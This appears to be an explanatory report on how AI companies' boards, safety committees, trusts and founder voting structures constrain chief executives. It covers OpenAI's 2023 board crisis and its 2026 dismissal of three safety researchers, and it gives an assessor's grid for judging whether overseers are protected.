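The chief executive's involvement in choosing directors did not explain the result. So directors he had no part in choosing can also be ineffective, perhaps because he controls the information they receive.

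Powerful chief executives may also keep accounting experts off the audit committee. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, analysed about 21,000 annual records of American companies from 2006 to 2017. An average company had a 13% chance of appointing such an expert to the committee. Moving from a fairly weak chief executive (25th percentile) to a fairly powerful one (75th percentile) cut that chance by 23%, to about 10%.

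The rules already barred chief executives from the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, but social ties between the chief executive and the committee's members still mattered a good deal. Bedford and colleagues also found no sign that experts avoided companies with powerful chief executives. Experts did not leave those companies more often or demand higher pay to join them.

### Limits of the evidence

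The studies cannot fully distinguish a captured board from a satisfied one. A good chief executive stays longer, so more directors join while he is in office, and the board may tolerate one bad year because it has reason to trust him. Researchers can adjust for how long he has been in office, but not for everything the directors know about him. Counting the directors appointed after he took office is also a crude measure, because it includes directors he opposed as well as those he recruited.

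Boards rarely dismiss chief executives (about 2.5% a year in the sample used by Coles and colleagues), so estimates of what boards do in a crisis depend on few cases.

According to *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, a more sympathetic board can even promote innovation, because managers worry less that one failed experiment will end their careers. With a loyal board, an AI company's chief executive could either take a reckless risk with a new model or delay it at great expense, without fearing dismissal. These studies measured pay, share returns, fraud and accounting controls, not how safely a company handles a dangerous technology. The safest conclusion is that an outsider can learn little from directors' formal independence about whether they will act against the chief executive.

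### OpenAI in November 2023

Few boards have had more legal power over a chief executive than OpenAI's did in 2023. Its non-profit parent controlled the commercial business. The parent's directors chose their own successors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

Three directors left during 2023 and the board did not replace them. That left six: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever later testified, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Without the votes of Altman and Brockman, a majority required all four of the other directors to agree.

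They dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

Over the weekend Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, supported Altman's return. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors pressed for Altman's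 return, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt.

By late on 21 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined him, with Taylor as chair. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

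### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner gave her fullest account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In October 2023, she said, two executives had shown the directors screenshots and other documents to support their complaints about him. She concluded that the board could not believe what he told it.

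Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that month that the law firm WilmerHale had not blamed safety concerns for Altman's dismissal, and that they had found him forthcoming. They added that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has said that Altman owned the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it.

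The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust, which fits Toner's complaint, since hers was mostly about whether directors could rely on what Altman told them. Probably nobody expected ChatGPT to become so important, and a board doesn't need to hear about every research demonstration. Inaccurate statements about safety processes would be far more serious, but the published summary of WilmerHale's findings doesn't settle whether Altman made any.

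### Making a dismissal last

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale accepted that they had acted within their discretion, but they could not keep him dismissed. A board needs several things besides votes to make a dismissal last, and OpenAI's board lacked most of them.

A board that wants to resist the chief executive needs to give employees an explanation they can judge. OpenAI's directors gave staff no examples to consider, so most had little reason to side with the board, and many stood to lose money if the share sale collapsed. Signing a public letter is also easier than refusing when nearly everyone else is signing, so the number of signatures probably overstates how many people would have left.

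A board that removes a chief executive also needs a successor who will keep supporting the decision, and a plan in case another company offers to hire the staff. Microsoft had the money and computing power to hire most of OpenAI's employees at once, which made their threat to leave credible. Without such an offer, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs one at a time.

WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning major partners, and without completing an inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner defended the decision by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known. Both points have merit, because executives are likely to find out about preparations to dismiss them.

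A board can avoid much of this problem by preparing while it isn't considering a dismissal. It could choose an emergency successor every year, keep a lawyer who doesn't work for management, and have the company's main contracts and share plans reviewed for anything that would turn a change of chief executive into a crisis. The chief executive would have no reason to take these steps as a sign that the directors had lost confidence in him.

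Investors can help force a chief executive out or bring one back. In June 2017 Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned after five large investors demanded it, even though he and his allies held substantial voting power. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, wanted its dismissed chief executive back, and many employees agreed. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive for safety reasons may face the same opposition, because the people who bear the risk are mostly outside the company and have no say in the decision.

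Dismissal is also too drastic for most disputes, and the power to stop one model is easier to use. If a board can only dismiss the chief executive, directors may allow a doubtful release rather than start a fight they could lose.

### The Safety and Security Committee from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, weeks after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left, the company's board created the SSC. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. The chief executive therefore sat on the committee that assessed his own company's safety practices. Its first task was to review those practices for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board.

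In September 2024, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee. Zico Kolter became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined D'Angelo and Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases and report on how models behaved afterwards. The committee was also to approve the criteria for a successful launch. OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including the power to delay one. That wording left unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors, including Altman, did not.

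Two state attorneys general settled part of this in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan because they supervise charities. In return for their agreement, OpenAI accepted several terms:

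- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
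- The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receive safety information.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, must have no seat on OpenAI Group's board.

The committee's power to halt a model that passes the company's own thresholds is unusually valuable because it remains even if an executive rewrites the thresholds to let a model through. The agreement also gives the committee authority from outside the company. A board can normally rewrite a committee's charter at its next meeting, but weakening these terms would risk a dispute with two states.

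The last term dealt with a more basic problem, which was that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board when OpenAI accepted the terms. As directors of the parent, they were largely supervising themselves.

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that he is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He therefore appears to meet the requirement for a second director without a seat on that board. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was also formerly a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

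In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also said that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. His appointment suggests that the board was willing to include a critic, but he is only one member of a committee, and there is no public record of how he or the others vote.

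The Foundation's board, which fills its own vacancies and includes Altman, still appoints the members. By late 2025, D'Angelo was the only other director who had joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. By Coles and colleagues' measure, the board was almost entirely co-opted. The measure probably overstates Altman's influence, because he had to negotiate with the departing directors over their first replacements in 2023, but the result is a reason to ask how the board finds its candidates.

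The committee's greatest weakness may be its lack of staff. Its members have other jobs, and OpenAI's public descriptions mention no analysts, engineers or lawyers who work for the committee alone. The committee hears from company leaders and has "regular engagement" with the safety teams. Employees can also write to it, as the three researchers dismissed in October did with Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. With even three or four technical staff of its own, the committee could read evaluation logs and notice a missing test without waiting for management to report it.

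### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than management or ordinary shareholders, can elect and remove a majority of the board. It holds this power through a single special share, called Class T, according to the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to persuade its chosen directors to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would.

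This power grew slowly. In December 2023, when the trust was a few months old, it elected one of five directors. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said then that the trust would not be able to remove the chief executive or any other employee, even with three of the five seats. The trust itself has no such power, but a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive.

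The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board selected the original ones in 2023. Anthropic says that existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" and that none may have a financial stake in the company. This means the trustees who appoint Anthropic directors also choose their own successors. Consultation still gives management some influence, because a candidate whom Amodei strongly opposed might find it hard to work with him.

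Amending the trust could be an easier way to weaken it than choosing friendly trustees. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It described this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. This power matters more since the listing, because the seven co-founders now hold their own special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If an amendment needed 75% of all votes and the founders' share counted towards it, the founders would need only about half of the remaining votes to pass one, and nobody could pass one without them. Anyone relying on the trust should therefore first check the exact threshold and which shares count.

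The founders' votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and issuing new shares cannot dilute those votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. But the founders cannot use them to elect or remove the trust's directors.

Amodei needs the support of other founders to decide how the founders' share is used. Each of the seven has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a decision takes four. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, would need two more votes. But the seven have worked together since before they left OpenAI in 2020, so Amodei can probably count on those votes in most disputes with outsiders.

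Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. An arrangement meant to keep the board independent therefore allows her to help choose directors. The harm should be limited if the trustees find their own candidates, but it could be considerable if they rely on the committee's suggestions.

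Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, whom Anthropic credits with overseeing the approval of more than 35 medicines. Deciding whether evidence justifies releasing a drug is good preparation for the committee's work, but neither man is known as an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee has more technical knowledge, but there is a stronger case that someone other than management chose Anthropic's directors.

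The trust has not yet faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. If its directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders could keep electing the rest of the board. They could also leave for a competitor or a new company and take much of the staff with them. The trust's legal powers would not prevent such departures, just as OpenAI's board could not prevent its employees from threatening to join Microsoft.

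### Founders who control the votes

Meta's directors are in a much weaker position. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the shares sold to the public carry one. He can therefore elect or remove every director, including any who wanted to dismiss him as chief executive.

Other shareholders cannot win a vote against management. In 2019, a proposal to give Meta, then called Facebook, an independent chair failed even though about 68% of the votes outside management's control supported it, according to the campaign group Open MIC. Meta also resisted shareholders who wanted votes on child safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Nobody could have replaced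 Meta's directors for failing to act sooner, though directors with more power might not have done so either.

Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026 and concentrated power in his hands when it listed its shares. A safety committee at either company can advise the founder, publish its disagreement or resign, but it cannot stop him unless he has made a commitment he cannot undo, such as a contract that an outsider can enforce.

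Voting control by founders doesn't always protect the chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but Sundar Pichai runs it. If the directors wanted to dismiss Pichai over an unsafe release and the founders agreed, neither he nor the other investors could reverse the decision. But Page and Brin could also protect him from the board, so this check depends on their judgement and their interest in safety.

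| Company | Who chooses most directors | Chief executive's part in that choice | How a dismissal could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors, who also choose their own successors | One vote on the Foundation's board | Staff and investors force the board to reverse it, as in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The trustees of the LTBT | Consultation, and one of seven votes on the founders' share | The other founders and much of the staff leave |
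| Meta | Zuckerberg | Full control | He replaces the directors |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Almost none | The two founders support the chief executive |

Founder control can make an AI company safer, because ordinary shareholders usually want a profitable model released soon and a founder they cannot remove is free to refuse. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and its founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they would gain from a hasty launch. But a founder whom shareholders cannot remove could also choose to release a dangerous model. Protecting directors from shareholders would give a company much of the benefit without that danger, provided that somebody other than the founder could still remove the founder as chief executive.

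## Protecting overseers from dismissal and budget cuts

A board that can dismiss the chief executive still needs someone to tell it when to do so. The head of evaluation and the chief auditor are more likely to tell the board if they expect to keep their jobs, pay and staff afterwards. Companies and governments have tried several ways to protect them.

### Seven protections

| Protection | How it works | How an executive could get round it |
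|---|---|---|
| Board consent | The chief executive cannot appoint or remove the overseer unless independent directors agree | Leave the post empty or install an acting head |
| Stated reasons | Whoever wants the removal must write down what the overseer did and when | Give a reason that nobody can check, such as a loss of confidence |
| Notice | The overseer stays in post for a set time after the directors hear of the plan | Put her on paid leave and cut off her access that day |
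| Fixed term | The overseer serves for a set number of years | Hint that renewal depends on her findings |
| Separate pay | Directors set her pay, and none of it depends on launches or revenue | Pay her mostly in company shares |
| Board-approved budget | Directors approve her money, staff and computing time | Promise computing time, then give it to another team |
| Private route to directors | She meets them regularly without management | Treat any extra meeting as disloyalty |

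These protections depend on one another. Directors can't judge a removal unless they are told the reasons for it, and notice is of little use if they can't block it. "Removal" must also cover transfers and demotions, because Lehman Brothers removed its risk officer by moving her to another job.

An AI company could copy, almost word for word, a rule from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and any other change to the post. If the officer is removed, the bank should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The directors should also approve the officer's pay and budget.

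AI companies have no equivalent supervisor to hear the reasons. OpenAI could instead give them to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already have an agreement with it on safety oversight, and Anthropic could give them to its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A fixed term protects an overseer only if the executive cannot end it early. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A single long term is better than a short renewable one, because an overseer who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

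Even without a launch bonus, an overseer who owns company shares may still lose money by delaying a launch. Suppose a head of evaluation would get a $200,000 bonus if a model launches by June. If the company abolishes the bonus but she owns $5 million in shares, and a delay would cut their price by 4%, she still stands to lose $200,000 by objecting. To reduce this conflict, the company could pay her more in cash, or sell her shares for her on a schedule fixed in advance.

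Employees' shares can also keep them quiet after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the terms that forced this choice after they became public.

A company can cut a safety team's budget without announcing it. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said his Superalignment team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A monthly record of the computing time the team requested and received would have let directors check Leike's complaint.

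### Keeping a bad overseer

These protections also make an incompetent or careless overseer harder to remove. She may miss dangers, or delay safe models because she doesn't understand the tests. The chief executive may be the first to notice.

In a hypothetical group of 100 heads of evaluation, 10 are careless. Chief executives who can dismiss them freely remove all 10, along with 27 good ones whose findings were inconvenient. Chief executives who need the board's consent remove only five careless ones and three good ones. Requiring consent therefore saves 24 good overseers and keeps five careless ones. This is worthwhile unless keeping a careless overseer does more than about five times as much harm as losing a good one. Counting the good overseers who keep their jobs by softening their findings would strengthen the case for protection.

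A board can reduce the downside by having outside specialists review the evaluators' work every year or two. It could also let the chief executive suspend an overseer in an emergency, if the directors hear both sides within days and a deputy from the overseer's department takes over in the meantime.

### Inspectors general

The largest test of these protections comes from the US government. Inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside, mostly under the Inspector General Act of 1978. At the large departments, the president nominates and the Senate confirms them. Under the Act, politics should play no part in the choice.

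An inspector general reports to the head of her agency, who with a few exceptions cannot stop her audits or investigations. She also reports to Congress twice a year. If she finds an especially serious problem, the agency's head must pass her report to Congress within seven days. She can also tell Congress if the president's proposed budget is too small for her to do her job.

The protection against dismissal is much weaker. Inspectors general have no fixed term, and the president can remove one without Congress's consent after giving Congress 30 days' notice. In his first term, Trump dismissed some of them with little explanation beyond saying he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for each removal, Law & Crime reports.

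On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Congress did not receive the required 30 days' notice. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings, so they could not use those 30 days to finish their work or warn anyone.

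Eight of the fired inspectors general sued in February 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes denied their request for an emergency order within two days, and Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight while the case continued.

In September 2025 Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the Act, and called the violation "obvious". She still refused to reinstate the inspectors because they had not shown irreparable harm. Missing 30 days of work did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Trump could also have dismissed them again after giving proper notice and reasons. Reyes postponed deciding on other remedies until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case. In July 2026, about 18 months after the dismissals, she was still arranging the next stage,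 and the inspectors had not regained their jobs or received back pay.

The White House has also used funding to pressure inspectors general. In October 2025 its budget office withheld funding from the council that supports them, and some of their websites went offline for a time.

Custom seems to have protected inspectors general more than the law did. Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981, but rehired some after objections in Congress. No later president dismissed inspectors general on that scale until 2025.

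The same custom can protect overseers who perhaps should be removed. In October 2024 a committee of fellow inspectors general found that Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security, had committed misconduct and recommended discipline up to and including removal. He disputed the findings. President Biden left him in office, and Trump kept him in January 2025 while dismissing most of the others.

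This shows that an AI company's notice rule needs an automatic consequence when someone breaks it. For example, the company's policy could freeze all major releases whenever the head of evaluation has left without the directors' consent. An executive who ignored the procedure would delay his own product launch. The inspectors' experience is weaker evidence about board consent, because Congress never had the power to refuse a dismissal.

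### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The related case concerned officials with stronger protection, the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

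On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. It also overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had upheld that protection. The Court made a serious argument against protecting officials from dismissal in general. The president answers to voters for how the government carries out the law, but needs subordinates to do the work. If he cannot remove them, he is responsible for decisions he doesn't control, and voters can't tell whom to blame. The Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

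After a dangerous release at an AI company, the chief executive could blame a head of evaluation whom he was not allowed to replace, and she could say that he had made the decision. But a chief executive gets his authority from the board rather than from voters. If the board keeps the power to remove the head of evaluation, both still answer to it, and the directors know whom to hold responsible.

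The argument against protecting overseers from dismissal is stronger for those who make decisions than for those who only report. The Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. He works for Congress and audits the executive branch without running any of it. Similarly, a protected auditor at an AI company would leave the chief executive free to run the business, while a protected official who could veto releases would share power with the chief executive.

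The justices left some posts undecided, including those at the Federal Reserve. The same day, they voted five to four to keep in place an order that stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. The government had not let her defend herself, according to the National Constitution Center. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that lifting the order "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment", Ballotpedia reports. A rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct protects very little if the accuser can also decide whether the misconduct happened.

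In her dissent in the FTC case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned of damage to many agencies that Congress had designed around expertise rather than party. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

The decision doesn't restrict private companies, which can still protect their overseers by charter or contract. But it makes it harder for Congress to create a federal AI regulator whose members the president cannot dismiss, so a company's safety overseers might have more legal protection than the officials who inspect it.

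### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A rule like the one for chief risk officers would not have covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026, because none of them ran a department. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

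*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation and suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

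| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still being written | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | What the rules said at the time, and what the messages contained |
| Balesni | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt, and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared | The same | How far the permission went, and what he shared |
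| Wang | She opened an executive's email by accident, reported it within minutes, and had already asked the company to remove her access | The access itself was not the problem | What the problem was |

On 8 October Korbak and the other two published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They mentioned a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to outside evaluators, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

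OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed, they alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter" but gave no details. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

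The company also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and later named four, including METR.

These fuller accounts still don't settle who is right. The company may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing trade secrets or private information, and the researchers may have done only what their colleagues were also doing. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed its specific reasons either.

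### A procedure that could have settled it

OpenAI could have cut off the researchers' access immediately and kept paying them while an independent investigator examined the case. This would have protected its secrets almost as well as dismissal did. The Safety and Security Committee, rather than management, would choose the investigator, who could see confidential material but not publish it. OpenAI would then have to state in writing which policy the researchers had allegedly broken, when, and what information was involved, and the researchers could reply.

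The investigator would also look at how OpenAI treated other employees. Suppose 40 of them had used Signal to talk to outside evaluators. The rule would look like a pretext if the company dismissed only the three who had pushed for more openness, but genuine if it dismissed everyone who had revealed a model design and nobody else. The investigator would publish a finding of a few sentences, even if the deleted messages made it impossible to tell whether the rule was a pretext.

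The SSC has the authority to ask management for the file on a safety matter, and it could still commission such an inquiry. News coverage of the dispute includes replies from OpenAI and its research leaders but none from the committee. The committee may have acted in private, but the remaining evaluators can't be reassured by an inquiry they don't know about.

Clearer rules would also help the company. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

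### Whistleblower laws

An employee who believes her company dismissed her for raising a safety concern may be able to sue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the main rules. The most specific is California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest AI models.

SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who assess or manage safety risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, they may report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell each person who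 uses it what the company has done in response every month. They must share these reports with directors every quarter, but need not share a report with a director or executive accused in it.

If an overseer sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her a great deal because the company holds most of the records.

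An older, broader California law protects other employees who report a suspected violation of any law to the government or to someone at the company who can deal with it. This protection matters more for AI safety now that SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding. An engineer who sees the company skip a test the framework requires can report it as a breach of the law.

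These protections leave out many people and situations:

- Contractors and outside evaluators generally don't count as employees.
- Employees in other states depend on whatever protection those states offer.
- Neither California law is written to protect someone who takes her concern to a journalist or to a non-profit such as METR.
- An engineer outside the risk teams has little protection if she reports something dangerous but legal.

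The third gap is relevant to the OpenAI case. The researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably not count as protected reports, whatever they discussed. The objections they raised with their own managers might count if they had good reason to think the danger was specific and catastrophic.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have promised not to retaliate against anyone who reports serious risks to the authorities. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public. But the directive applies only if EU law governs their contracts, which isn't the case for most evaluators at the leading American companies.

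Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta must also obey the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. An evaluator could use it if her company lied to investors about a safety test, but not if the company told them the truth and released a dangerous model anyway.

All these laws put the burden on the person who has lost her job. She has to find a lawyer, risk her reputation in a small industry and perhaps wait years for a judgment, by which time the model she objected to may have been replaced several times. SB 53 lets her ask a court for a temporary order that could return her to work while the case continues.

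## Judging a company's arrangement

Whistleblower laws help an overseer after she has lost her job. An investor, a regulator or a new director needs to know before then whether one executive could improperly influence the people who test, release and audit a company's models. Much of that information is in documents that the company publishes or must show to its directors.

### An assessor's procedure

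The assessor starts with a grid of three rows (safety evaluation, the release decision and audit) and five columns, one for each means of control: appointment and removal, pay and budget, information, scope of work, and changing the rules. In each of the 15 boxes she writes who decides and whose consent they need.

She then picks one person, normally the chief executive, and marks every box in which that person can act alone. Someone who needs consent only from people they can dismiss still counts as acting alone. If nothing in writing limits an ordinary management power, such as hiring or setting pay, she assumes the chief executive has it, because that is how most companies work. If the documents conflict or leave some other question open, she writes "unknown".

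Finally, she counts the functions with at least one marked box. One is enough, since any of the five powers can bend an overseer.

In a hypothetical company, the chief executive needs the board's consent to remove the head of evaluation, but sets her budget and chooses which models she tests. A board committee with its own staff must approve every release. The committee also hires, pays and directs the chief auditor, but the chief executive decides which logs she can read. The chief executive could therefore distort evaluation and audit, using three of the 15 powers. The board could prevent this by taking over those three powers, without moving anyone to another department.

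When some boxes are unknown, the assessor should total the executive's powers twice, once assuming he holds all the unknown ones and once assuming he holds none of them. A director can then ask about the boxes that account for the difference. An outsider who cannot ask should lean towards the higher total, since a company with a reassuring answer has good reason to publish it.

| Means of control | What to find out | Where to look |
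|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the overseer, and who must agree to her removal | Charter for directors, committee terms for auditors, safety policy for evaluators |
| Pay and budget | Who sets her pay, staff and computing time | Committee terms, prospectus, evaluator contract |
| Information | What she can see without asking management | Safety policy, committee terms, evaluator contract |
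| Scope of work | Who chooses the models and tests | Safety policy, audit plan, evaluator contract |
| Changing the rules | Who can amend them, and with how much notice | Charter, prospectus, earlier versions of the safety policy |

Some of these documents are more reliable than others. A company usually needs a shareholder vote to change its charter, and an evaluator can enforce a contract, but management may be able to rewrite a safety policy quickly. A prospectus is useful because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits.

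Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of employee shares that carries votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Someone who read only Anthropic's safety policy would miss this. Under this arrangement, the chief executive also cannot weaken the trust alone, because he would need the votes of at least three other founders and then the support of the employees.

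### Warning signs

An evaluation that ends after the release decision cannot have informed it. Kodama and Chen report that the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, so an assessor should ask about any system card that describes only a few days of testing. xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

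A company that has never recorded an override may have good relations between its evaluators and executives, or it may keep poor records. Even if executives overrule evaluators in 5% of decisions, a company that makes 40 decisions has about a 13% chance of having no overrides (0.95⁴⁰). A lack of recorded overrides is a reason to interview the evaluators, but it doesn't prove that anyone hid something.

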